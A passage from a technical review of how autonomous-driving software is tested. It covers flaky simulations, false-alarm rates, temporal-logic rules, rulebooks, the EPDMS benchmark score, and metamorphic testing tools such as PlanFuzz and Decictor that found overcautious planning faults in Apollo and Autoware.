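3. It feeds those messages to the planner alone and checks whether the same path comes out.

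DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths, while rerunning the full scenarios reproduced an average of only 1,116. DeFT also recreated the faulty path behind each of the 658 collisions every time.

This is a large improvement for an engineer trying to fix a known fault. But DeFT does not solve the oracle problem, because something still has to recognise the failure in the first run. After a repair, the test shows that the planner no longer produces the faulty path, but the new path could be bad in another way.

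Other studies have found flaky tests too, at quite different rates:

- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.
- Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).
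- *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with identical starting conditions.

These rates are hard to compare, partly because the denominators differ. In Apollo, 187 collisions did not recur every time, which is 28% of the collisions but only 3% of all scenarios. A low overall rate can therefore hide a high rate among the failures, which are the runs a tester cares about most.

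The simulator can also cause results to vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) among the causes. One remedy is to run each scenario in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises scenarios on which the simulators agree, since those results are probably more reliable. This helps to filter out quirks of one simulator. But if both use the same inadequate check, a run with a needless stop will pass in both.

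A driving system's behaviour can also depend on how it got into a situation. Li and colleagues compared a car that starts braking at 27.5 m/s with one that has already slowed to 27.5 m/s from 30 m/s. The first car needed 26 metres more to stop with Apollo in control, and 22 metres more with Autoware. Seven of the eight systems they tested braked inconsistently in this way, so a system that passes a test from one starting point may fail from a later point on the same drive.

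Sometimes a test never produces the situation it was designed to check. For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (2022), Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 testing experts. Eleven described difficulty in creating the situation they wanted to test, since the car may actively avoid it. When the situation doesn't occur, a pass is no evidence of how the car would have handled it.

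### Rare failures and false alarms

Errors in an oracle matter more when bad drives are rare. Suppose a tester has 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The oracle catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It therefore catches 80 bad runs, but it also flags 5% of 9,900 good runs, which is 495. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%.$$

About six flags in seven are false alarms, even though the oracle judges 95% of good runs correctly. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

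| Assumption | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Oracle catches every bad run | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Oracle wrongly flags 1% of good runs | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Only 10 of the 10,000 runs are bad | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

Perfect detection barely improves the share, while cutting false alarms to a fifth roughly triples it.

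The share of bad runs depends heavily on how testers choose scenarios. In the experiment by Huai and colleagues, 77% of the scenarios from the tool BehAVExplor ended in a collision, compared with 2% of those from scenoRITA. If the failures an oracle looked for were this common, an oracle with the error rates above would be right in about 98% of its flags on BehAVExplor's scenarios and 23% on scenoRITA's. An oracle that does well on scenarios designed to cause trouble may therefore produce mostly false alarms on ordinary driving.

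People have to separate the real failures from the false alarms. If each review takes three minutes, checking all 575 flagged runs takes nearly 29 hours, or about 22 minutes for each real failure. That is still far less than the 500 hours needed to watch all 10,000 runs. But a developer may have to repeat the work for every software update, and adding more checks increases the number of runs to review. Ten independent checks that each flag 5% of good runs would together flag about 40% of them. In practice, checks often flag the same runs, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

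Reviewers make mistakes as well. If they misjudge 5% of the flagged runs, they will confirm 76 of the 80 real failures but also about 25 of the 495 false alarms. Roughly a quarter of the "confirmed" failures would then be acceptable driving. Rerunning each flagged scenario might remove some false alarms, but keeping only failures that recurred every time would have thrown out 28% of the Apollo collisions.

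The 20 bad runs that the oracle missed take much longer to find. They are scattered among 9,425 unflagged runs, so a reviewer picking runs at random would watch about 470 of them, for nearly 24 hours, to find each one. A tester can therefore measure an oracle's false alarms fairly quickly by reviewing its flags, but usually has a much less accurate estimate of how many failures it misses.

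## How far can written rules and driving scores go?

A tester who cannot fully specify good driving can still write rules for parts of it, such as "don't brake harder than necessary" or "move off when the light turns green". To turn such a rule into an automatic check, the tester picks quantities that the simulator records, sets limits on them, and states when the limits apply. For example, "harder than necessary" might become "at more than 4 m/s²", which a program can check but which no longer takes into account whether the braking was necessary.

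### From a sentence to a number

Testers often write such checks in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means that a condition holds at every moment, and $\mathbf{F}$ means that it holds at some moment. An interval restricts an operator to a time window, so $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the next three seconds".

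Suppose the tested car is approaching a stationary van. Let $d$ be the gap to the van in metres and $b$ the car's deceleration in m/s². Two possible rules are that the gap never falls below 2 metres and that the deceleration never exceeds 4 m/s²:

$$\mathbf{G}(d \geq 2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}(b \leq 4).$$

The table follows the car for four seconds. Each deceleration applies until the next row.

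| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap $d$ (m) | Deceleration $b$ (m/s²) | $d - 2$ | $4 - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 30 | 1 | 28 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9.25 | 4.5 | 7.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last two columns give the margin by which the car keeps each rule at each moment. The robustness value of a $\mathbf{G}$ rule is the smallest margin in the trace. For the gap rule it is 0.5, so the car keeps the rule with half a metre to spare. For the braking rule it is −0.5, so the car breaks the rule by half a metre per second squared.

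An $\mathbf{F}$ rule takes the largest margin, because it has to hold at only one moment. Two rules joined with "and" take the smaller of their values, which here is −0.5. That comparison mixes metres with metres per second squared, so testers should put the values on a common scale before joining rules.

Robustness makes it possible to search for failures automatically. It shows how close a passing run came to failing, which a pass/fail result does not. A search program can therefore keep the scenarios with the smallest margins, alter them slightly, and run them again.

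The robustness value also has a weakness, because it depends only on the worst moment of a trip. A car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² once gets the same value as one that does so twenty times.

### Languages for driving rules

*Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, presents AVUnit, a tool built around this kind of search, with one language for describing scenarios and another for writing rules. The rules can refer to distances, speeds, accelerations, and the gap between an object's position in the simulator and the driving system's estimate of it. A tester can therefore require the system to track another car accurately whenever that car is within 50 metres. The search found 19 kinds of issue in Apollo, which handled complex intersections and lane changes poorly.

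AVUnit leaves the choice of rules to the tester. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) took their rules from traffic law. They could express in their language 57 of the 60 Chinese traffic rules they examined. One of the other three tells drivers to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24 of the rules in the simulator, mostly because its maps lacked features such as railway crossings. Apollo broke 14 of those.

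Some of these rules cover needless caution. The Chinese rule on green lights says that vehicles may pass, as long as turning vehicles don't hinder others. Sun and colleagues write the main part roughly as

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{green} \wedge \text{at the line} \wedge \neg\,\text{priority traffic} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(\text{speed} > 0.5)\big).$$

One rule requires the car to be moving within two time steps if the light is green, the car is within two metres of the stop line or junction, and no vehicle or pedestrian ahead has priority. This check would flag a robotaxi that sat through a green light for no reason.

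But the translation has turned the law's permission to go into an obligation. It also adds numbers that are not in the law, and a car creeping forward at 1 km/h would pass the check. The condition doesn't include whether the road beyond the junction is clear. Many countries forbid drivers to enter a junction that they cannot leave, so a car waiting for a queue to clear could fail the check while obeying another law.

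In one test of the yellow-light rule, Apollo had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, so it should have continued. Instead, it waited so long that it crossed on red. Sun and colleagues point out that a car can break this rule either by failing to go, which is inefficient, or by failing to stop, which is dangerous. Their search therefore splits each law into the different ways of breaking it and looks for an example of each. Otherwise, it might keep finding the same obvious failure and miss the subtle one.

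Evans, Soffa and Elbaum designed a language to express other people's oracles in one form, so that they can be compared. It has no rules of its own. It can express things that must never happen, things that must happen eventually, things that are bad only if they last too long, and events in a particular order. For example, an oracle can count a collision only if the car had been braking for more than two seconds just before it.

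Three sets of checks, taken from the course's grading rubric, a 2019 competition in the CARLA simulator, and Apollo, ranked 474 student programs differently. Each program's score was averaged over thirty runs, so chance probably explains little of the difference. Experienced people wrote all three sets, so the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what they chose to check and how heavily they weighted it. A team that improves its car by one of these measures could make it worse by another.

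### Thresholds for comfort

Apollo's grading criteria are also the basis of scenoRITA, one of the scenario generators in the DeFT experiments. Most earlier generators checked only for collisions or for leaving the road. Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023), in *SCENORITA*, used five checks, two of which concern comfort:

| Check | The car fails if it |
|---|---|
| Collision | hits something, unless another vehicle ran into it from behind or was on a lane boundary at the time |
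| Speeding | exceeds the limit by more than 8 km/h |
| Lane change | spends more than 5 seconds on the boundary between lanes |
| Fast acceleration | accelerates at more than 4 m/s² |
| Hard braking | decelerates at more than 4 m/s² |

The testing tool scenoRITA checks for hard braking and fast acceleration to detect driving that induces motion sickness. In tests on Apollo, it found 1,146 distinct safety and comfort violations, compared with 7 and 37 for two earlier tools. Part of this gap arises because the earlier tools did not check for speeding, hard braking or fast acceleration.

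The hard-braking check, like any fixed limit on deceleration, doesn't account for whether the car needed to brake. A car that brakes at 4.2 m/s² for a pedestrian fails, while one that brakes at 3.9 m/s² for no reason on an empty road passes. scenoRITA reduces the first problem by giving the tested car ample time to react to other road users, but it still misses unnecessary braking below the limit.

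A single peak is also a crude measure of motion sickness, which usually builds up over a ride. A car that repeatedly surges and brakes at 3 m/s² would pass both comfort checks.

### Putting rules in order

Rules like these sometimes conflict. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo that was driving beside a scooter rider when the rider fell into the road. The car swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. An oracle that failed every departure from the lane would have failed this drive, even though the swerve avoided hitting the rider.

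Rulebooks deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule $r$ assigns every possible drive $x$ a number $r(x) \geq 0$ for how badly the drive breaks it, where zero means full compliance. For example, a speed rule could count the seconds spent above the limit. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car scores 1 m on the lane-keeping rule if the furthest it strays into the next lane is one metre.

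A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that $y$ breaks more badly. A car may therefore break a lower-priority rule to keep a higher-priority one.

In the simplest example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so crossing is better.

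Another of their examples gives the car four ways to deal with an obstacle in its lane. A 1 means that the path breaks the rule:

| Path | Gets stuck | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line and pass with room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: as C, but on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

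Suppose getting stuck has the highest priority and path length the lowest, and neither the lane line nor the distance to the obstacle has priority over the other. Then A is the worst path and C beats D, but the rulebook does not rank B against C. B becomes the best path if the tester puts the lane line above the distance, and C does if the tester chooses the opposite order.

Leaving some pairs unranked is useful because there are often several good ways through a scene. A tester can then reject A without having to choose between squeezing past and crossing the line.

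This rulebook would rank driving slowly between the two cardboard boxes above stopping for ever, because its rule about getting stuck takes priority over its rule about distance. The planning code that Wan and colleagues examined had no such ordering, and it always kept a wide margin around objects, even when that left the car stuck. Because a rulebook only ranks drives against each other, a tester can mark the stop as a failure only by comparing it with a second path, and has to know that the car could have taken that path safely.

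Chang and colleagues tested how well a rulebook matches human opinion. They wrote 19 rules and sorted them into groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, so that users could rank a few groups instead of every pair of rules. People then chose between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios, and the rulebook's rankings matched human preferences on about 81% of pairs. This is close to the best result to be expected, because the typical annotator agreed with the overall human preference only about 84% of the time.

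However, the comparison left out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset could not support them. Chang and colleagues argue that adding these rules would not hurt the result, since they rank last. Even if that is right, the 81% is little evidence about needless stops or harsh braking, which those rules cover.

The wording of a rule mattered as well. "Keep to the correct side" can sensibly mean that the whole car must be on that side of the road, which was the default, or only its centre point. When Chang and colleagues switched to the centre point, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs, and agreement with people fell by two percentage points.

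### The EPDMS score

A developer comparing many systems usually wants one number for each. A widely used one is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, made it the main measure of NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark built from recordings of human driving. The tested system receives camera images from a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A simulator carries out the plan and scores the result:

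$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \text{DDC} \cdot \text{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,(\text{EP} + \text{TTC}) + 2\,(\text{LK} + \text{HC} + \text{EC})}{16}$$

| Component | What it checks | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | The car causes no collision | 0, ½ or 1 |
| DAC, drivable area | The whole car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 |
| DDC, driving direction | The car does not drive against the traffic direction | 0, ½ or 1 |
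| TLC, traffic lights | The car does not run a red light | 0 or 1 |
| EP, progress | Distance covered along the route, relative to a safe upper limit | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | The car is never about to hit something | 0 or 1 |
| LK, lane keeping | The car does not stay far from the lane centre for long | 0 or 1 |
| HC, history comfort | The plan continues the car's earlier motion smoothly | 0 or 1 |
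| EC, extended comfort | Successive plans have similar acceleration and jerk | 0 or 1 |

The first four components multiply everything else, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The other five form a weighted average, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. *MORE* (2026) explains that the upper limit for progress comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) adds that the lane-keeping check is turned off at intersections, where the marked lane centres may be unreliable.

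The score also has a filter for justified breaches. For each component $m$ except extended comfort, the car's result becomes

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0,\\ m(\text{car}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the human driver in the recording scored zero on a component, the tested car gets full marks for it. Cao and colleagues introduced this rule so that the car would not lose marks for sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, or because of errors in the map labels.

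Take a car that passes a parked van by crossing into the oncoming lane. Suppose it scores ½ for driving direction, 0 for lane keeping, 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else. Without the filter, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{5(0.8 + 1) + 2(0 + 1 + 1)}{16} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.41.$$

If the human driver also passed the van and scored zero on both driving direction and lane keeping, the filter sets both to 1, and the score rises to $15/16 \approx 0.94$. The filter changes a score only if the human scored exactly zero. If the human also got ½ for driving direction, the car keeps its ½ and the score is only 0.47.

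A car that stands still on a clear road makes no progress but can score 1 on everything else, which gives it $11/16 \approx 0.69$. Without the filter, this pointless stop scores well above the sensible overtaking manoeuvre.

The filter is not always active. NAVSIM v2 tests each system in two stages. The second stage uses computer-generated views from positions near where the first plan might have ended, to see whether the system can recover from small deviations. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter does not apply to the generated scenes, so if a van blocks the lane in one of them, a car that waits behind it could outscore a car that goes around.

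The filter can also excuse violations that should count against the car. It checks whether the human broke the same rule somewhere in the scene, but not whether the same reason applied to the car. If the human crossed the line to pass a van and the tested car drifted across it further on, the car would still get full marks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving is not always safe.

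### What a single number hides

Two systems can have almost the same EPDMS and drive quite differently. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, report scores for several systems on a large single-stage test set:

| System | EPDMS | Drivable area | Progress | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.3 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 85.4 | 98.3 | 82.8 | 47.5 |

GTRS-Dense left the road less often, but its successive plans clashed in more than half of the scenes. A passenger might feel this as repeated speeding up and slowing down. Extended comfort makes up only an eighth of the weighted average, so the problem hardly affects the total. Cao and colleagues discourage using EPDMS on this test set because it omits the second stage, but their leaderboard shows the same pattern. In March 2026 the top entry was PDM-Closed, with an EPDMS of 56.6. It passed the extended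 comfort check in only 36% of first-stage scenes, compared with 79% for LTF, whose EPDMS was 25.1.

A tester looking for rough driving should therefore read the components separately, and not recalculate the total score from their averages. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns against this for an earlier version of the score, and the warning applies here too. Suppose a car collides in one of two scenes and leaves the road in the other. It averages 0.5 on both the collision and the road component, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. But the car scored zero in both scenes, so its true average is zero.

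Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *DriveFuture* (2026) puts an asterisk on results from before the benchmark's maintainers corrected an error in the human filter. Autoware's developers have built the same components into their analysis tools. According to the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, those tools report which components are available and give a total only if none is missing. That is sensible for a partial oracle, because a missing check should not be counted as a pass.

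The main evidence for EPDMS is that, across 83 planners, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the score from a full closed-loop simulator, which needs more computation. Cao and colleagues left traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort out of this comparison because the simulator did not support them. The result shows that two written scores agree with each other, but it does not show whether either agrees with people's judgements.

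### Behaviour that no rule covers

All of these checks miss some of the behaviour that annoys passengers most. EPDMS cannot detect a bad route, because the benchmark tells the system whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. Chang and colleagues' progress rule requires only that the car reach its target, so a car that arrives after a long detour complies fully.

The two four-second stages are also too short to distinguish a brief pause from a 50-minute stop. Neither EPDMS nor the 19 rules measure how long the car holds up the vehicles behind it.

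The progress score also depends on the reference planner, PDM-Closed. If PDM-Closed is too cautious in a scene, an equally cautious car can still get full marks.

Testers can add a rule for each gap they notice, but each new rule may also flag good drives. When Chang and colleagues searched for breaches of their rules in ordinary scenarios without pedestrians, a simple rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 77% of runs, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning did so in 97%. The search was designed to find breaches, so everyday rates would be lower, but a tester who failed every run with a breach would have rejected most of these runs.

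### Rules that should give way

Ranking the rules reduces this problem, but the right order depends on the situation. In one scenario from Chang and colleagues, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rulebook ranked a path that swerved away highest, because it put keeping a distance above driving predictably. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians were responsible for being so close.

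Choosing a separate order of priorities for each scenario raised agreement with people from 81% to 85–86%. Some of that gain may be overfitting, because the same human choices seem to have been used both to tune the priorities and to measure agreement. A tester would also need to know the right order for a new scenario before anyone had judged it, so some researchers train judges to decide which rules apply in each scene.

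People may not agree on the order. Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They read this as putting the passenger's comfort above keeping to the correct side of the road. Many drivers would do the same if the road were empty, but under a rulebook that ranks road rules above comfort, driving through the water would be the better choice.

For the pedestrians, they suggest separating breaches that the tested car causes from breaches that others cause. scenoRITA and EPDMS already do this for collisions, where it is often clear who ran into whom. This is harder for a distance rule, because a car and a pedestrian moving towards each other both close the gap.

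## What is revealed by changing the scene in ways that should not matter?

A rule that judges one drive at a time needs a limit, such as how close the car may come to an obstacle or how hard it may brake. Testers can avoid many of these limits by comparing two drives. They run a scenario, change something that should make no difference, and run it again. If the car drives normally the first time but stops when testers add a box well clear of its lane, something is wrong, even though nobody has defined good driving for that street.

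This is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown.

### Relations between inputs and outputs

Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes sines but has no table of correct values. The sine function repeats every $2\pi$, so for every $x$

$$\sin(x) = \sin(x + 2\pi).$$

The tester runs the program on 1 and on $1 + 2\pi \approx 7.283$. If it returns 0.841 for the first and 0.827 for the second, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can report a fault without knowing which.

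Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give the general form. A metamorphic relation for a program $P$ consists of a condition $r_i$ on two inputs and a condition $r_o$ on the two outputs, such that

$$\forall x\ \forall y:\quad r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y)).$$

For the sine program, $r_i(x, y)$ is $y = x + 2\pi$, and $r_o$ holds when the two outputs are equal, apart from rounding. Testers call $x$ the source test case and $y$ the follow-up test case.

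Satisfying the relation is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient. For example, a program that returns zero for every input passes the sine test. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses the example of the factorial, where $(n+1)!$ must equal $(n+1) \times n!$. A program that always returned twice the right factorial would pass that test, because the relation only compares the program's answers with each other.

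In driving, the inputs are scenarios and the outputs are recorded drives. Some relations require the driving to stay the same, for example when a tester adds a parked bicycle behind a hedge. Others require it to change in a known direction, such as slowing down when it starts to rain. Two drives through the same street never match to the centimetre, so the tester has to choose a tolerance for both kinds of relation.

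The method also works on a single module. In *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) changed the brightness of the image area around an obstacle and found that Apollo's camera module gave conflicting detections. But a car can stop needlessly even when every detection is correct, so finding such stops requires comparing the car's decisions before and after such a change.

### Objects outside the lane

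PlanFuzz, the testing tool with which Wan and colleagues found the stop between the cardboard boxes, uses relations they call planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving task, a set of conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the car must keep up if every object meets its condition. For a car following its lane, the required behaviour is not to stop. The conditions depend on the type of object:

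| Object | Condition |
|---|---|
| Stationary object, such as a box or parked bicycle | It lies completely outside the lanes that the car plans to use |
| Vehicle | It is following the car, or is driving elsewhere and shows no intention of entering the car's lanes |
| Pedestrian | They are off the road, standing or walking, and show no intention of entering the car's lanes |

Wan and colleagues took these conditions from ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and kept them conservative. They wrote invariants for eight driving tasks, including changing lanes, parking and crossing junctions. Each source test case is a recorded simulation in which the car drove normally, and the follow-up adds objects that meet the conditions.

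Apollo's lane check shows how an invariant can expose a fault. Before following a lane, Apollo 5.0 calculates the free width. It starts with the lane's edges, moves them inwards if an obstacle is near, and compares the remaining gap with the width of the car, which it takes to be 2.11 metres. It also keeps a buffer of 0.4 metres from every stationary obstacle.

Take a lane 2.7 metres wide, with a box 0.05 metres outside each edge. Measured from the centre of the lane, the calculation goes as follows:

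| | Left (m) | Right (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lane | −1.35 | 1.35 |
| Near side of the box | −1.40 | 1.40 |
| Near side of the box plus buffer | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Limit that Apollo uses | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The computed gap of 2.0 metres is less than 2.11, so Apollo marks the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road the car then stops and stays there. The lane is actually empty, and the real gap between the boxes is 2.8 metres, which would leave a car driving down the middle about 34 centimetres on each side.

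It is reasonable to keep a buffer between the car and obstacles. The fault is that Apollo uses the same 0.4 metres whatever the car's speed and wherever the obstacle is, and stops the car if the buffer doesn't fit. With boxes right at the lane's edges, this code would treat any lane narrower than 2.91 metres as blocked. A tester who used only wide roads would never see the stop. Autoware had a similar check with a buffer of 1.2 metres.

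Thirty-four centimetres would be too tight at 50 miles per hour, but most drivers would slow down and go through. The invariant allows for this because it forbids only stopping.

### Searching for the fault

Placing boxes at random is a slow way to find such a fault. PlanFuzz therefore generates objects freely, then moves any that break a condition to the nearest position that satisfies it. If a box lands in the lane, for instance, PlanFuzz moves it just outside. This also tends to put boxes where they trigger the fault.

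PlanFuzz also looks inside the planning code to see how close it came to a stop decision. Suppose the left box is in place and the search is moving the right one:

| Right box | Computed gap (m) | Gap minus car width (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2.35 | 0.24 | Go |
| 0.2 m outside the lane | 2.15 | 0.04 | Go |
| 0.05 m outside the lane | 2.00 | −0.11 | Stop |

The shrinking difference shows that 0.2 metres was nearly close enough, which the decision alone would not reveal. Similarly, a robustness value shows how close a passing run came to failing.

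On starting points that had led to faults, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each fault. It took 208 seconds without the guidance from the code, and 165 seconds without the step that moves objects into permitted positions. A general-purpose tool that altered the planner's inputs with neither feature found no faults in 24 hours.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware and found nine distinct flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight came from overcautious settings or logic, and the other was probably an ordinary programming mistake.

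One of them affects junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for each to leave. It counts anything within 5 metres of a lane, although even motorway lanes are only about 3.6 metres wide. A bicycle parked off the road can therefore be added to the list, and the car may wait indefinitely for it to leave.

Another stops Apollo from changing lanes. The code treats the new lane as occupied if any part of a nearby vehicle is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a car 2.11 metres wide is following directly behind Apollo. The car's centre is 3.5 metres from the centre of the new lane, so its near side is about 2.45 metres away. Apollo then gives up the lane change, even though the car is 70 centimetres outside the new lane.

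A collision check would not have caught either fault. A timeout would have caught the first but might not have caught the second, because the car might only have missed its turn and taken a longer route.

The researchers manually checked all nine flaws that PlanFuzz reported and found no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the researchers were checking their own tool's results. If PlanFuzz's long-run false alarm rate were 28%, nine reported flaws would still all be genuine about one time in twenty.

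PlanFuzz gives the planner the exact position and size of every object, so a wrong detection can never cause a stop. This makes the cause of a stop easier to identify, but PlanFuzz therefore cannot find cases where a car brakes because it mistakes a shadow for an object.

PlanFuzz can miss planning faults too. The search may end too early, or a fault may appear only on a type of road that the recordings don't include. PlanFuzz also needs the planner's source code, and somebody has to mark where in that code a stop decision occurs. Marking took less than an hour for the planners in the study, but a planner that is a single trained network has no such place to mark.

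Many scenes fall outside the invariants. If a box sticks one centimetre into the lane, or a pedestrian might be about to cross, the condition fails and PlanFuzz does not assess the stop, however unreasonable it is.

### Changes that leave the best path open

A car can take a poor path without stopping, so an invariant against stopping would not detect the problem. Decictor, a tool by Cheng and colleagues, looks for these cases. It starts from a scenario in which people have confirmed that the car takes the best path, adds traffic cones or moving vehicles that should leave that path free, and checks whether the car still takes it.

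Moving vehicles make this harder, because a vehicle can be harmless now and in the way three seconds later. Decictor plans each added vehicle's route in steps of two seconds. For each step it calculates the area that the vehicle could reach, and removes the area that the tested car covered during those two seconds of its original drive:

$$\text{allowed area} = \text{reachable area} \setminus \text{area the tested car covers}.$$

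It also removes the areas that the other vehicles cover, since disturbing them might disturb the tested car indirectly. The added vehicle's next position must lie in the remaining area. If no area remains, Decictor abandons that vehicle.

After running the changed scenario, Decictor divides the map into cells two metres across and lists the cells that the car's path passes through. Let $C$ be the cells of the original path and $C'$ those of the new one. The paths count as equivalent if

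$$\frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|} > 0.6,$$

where the top line counts the cells that both paths share and the bottom line counts those in either.

Suppose the original path is 60 metres long and straight, so it covers 30 cells. In the changed scenario the car moves into the next lane for a while and comes back. Its new path covers 32 cells, 18 of which belong to the original path too. The overlap is

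$$\frac{18}{30 + 32 - 18} = \frac{18}{44} \approx 0.41,$$

and Decictor flags the run. If the car had only wandered a little, sharing 25 cells out of 30, the overlap would have been $25/35 \approx 0.71$, which passes. For two paths with the same number of cells, the threshold means that they must share more than three quarters of them.

Oddly, this measure flags a 20-cell lane change on a short trip but not on a long one. On a straight trip of 200 cells, leaving the lane for 20 of them gives an overlap of $180/220 \approx 0.82$. Also, if the original path runs close to the border between two columns of cells, a shift of a few centimetres can move the car into entirely different cells.

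The measure also leaves out time. A car that stops for a minute and then continues along the same path still has an overlap of 1. Decictor therefore checks path choice, and would miss most needless stops and all hard braking on the right path.

### What Decictor found in Apollo

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in six starting scenarios, giving each tool four hours per scenario and repeating the experiment ten times. Summed over the six scenarios, Decictor flagged an average of 63.9 cases per experiment, and the best alternative flagged 35.4. The alternative made the same kind of harmless changes but picked them at random, whereas Decictor kept the scenarios in which the car's path, speed or heading had already begun to differ from the original.

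A flagged case counted as confirmed only if all the authors reviewed it and agreed that the new path was worse. This left 38.7 of Decictor's 63.9 cases (61%) and 20.9 of the random version's 35.4 (59%). The guided search therefore found nearly twice as many confirmed problems, but each of its flags was only about as likely to be confirmed as one from the random version.

The share of confirmed cases varied a great deal between scenarios:

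| Starting scenario | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 9.0 | 9.0 | 100% |
| Crossing an intersection | 12.1 | 9.4 | 78% |
| Right turn | 11.9 | 8.6 | 72% |
| U-turn | 15.7 | 6.7 | 43% |
| Left turn | 9.4 | 3.9 | 41% |
| Exiting the road | 5.8 | 1.1 | 19% |

Some of the other 39% of flags may have been cases where people reasonably disagree about the driving, rather than false alarms, because a single dissenting author was enough to exclude a case.

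Other unconfirmed flags may have come from changes that were not harmless. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by replaying the original drive in the changed scene, and the car could still complete it in 97.9% of cases. At about 78 seconds per run, the six four-hour sessions allow roughly 1,100 runs, so the remaining 2.1% would be about 23 runs, nearly as many as the 25 unconfirmed flags. But the figures for individual scenarios suggest that the two groups don't overlap much, since crossing an intersection had both the highest share of invalid changes (3.4%) and one of the highest shares of confirmed cases.

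The replay also tests only whether the car could still use the original path. It may no longer have been the best one.

About two thirds of the flagged cases were likely caused by misjudged space around stationary obstacles. In one, Apollo avoided a lane 3.5 metres wide because of two obstacles near the exit of a junction, although the car was 2.1 metres wide. This looks much like the stop between the boxes, but here another lane was available, so the car took a worse path instead of stopping.

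### Why the narrow relations gave fewer false alarms

None of the nine flaws PlanFuzz reported was a false alarm, while only 61% of Decictor's flags were confirmed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because PlanFuzz reports each faulty piece of code once, however many scenes trigger it, but Decictor may flag dozens of scenes that share one cause. Even so, there are good reasons to expect their false-alarm rates to differ.

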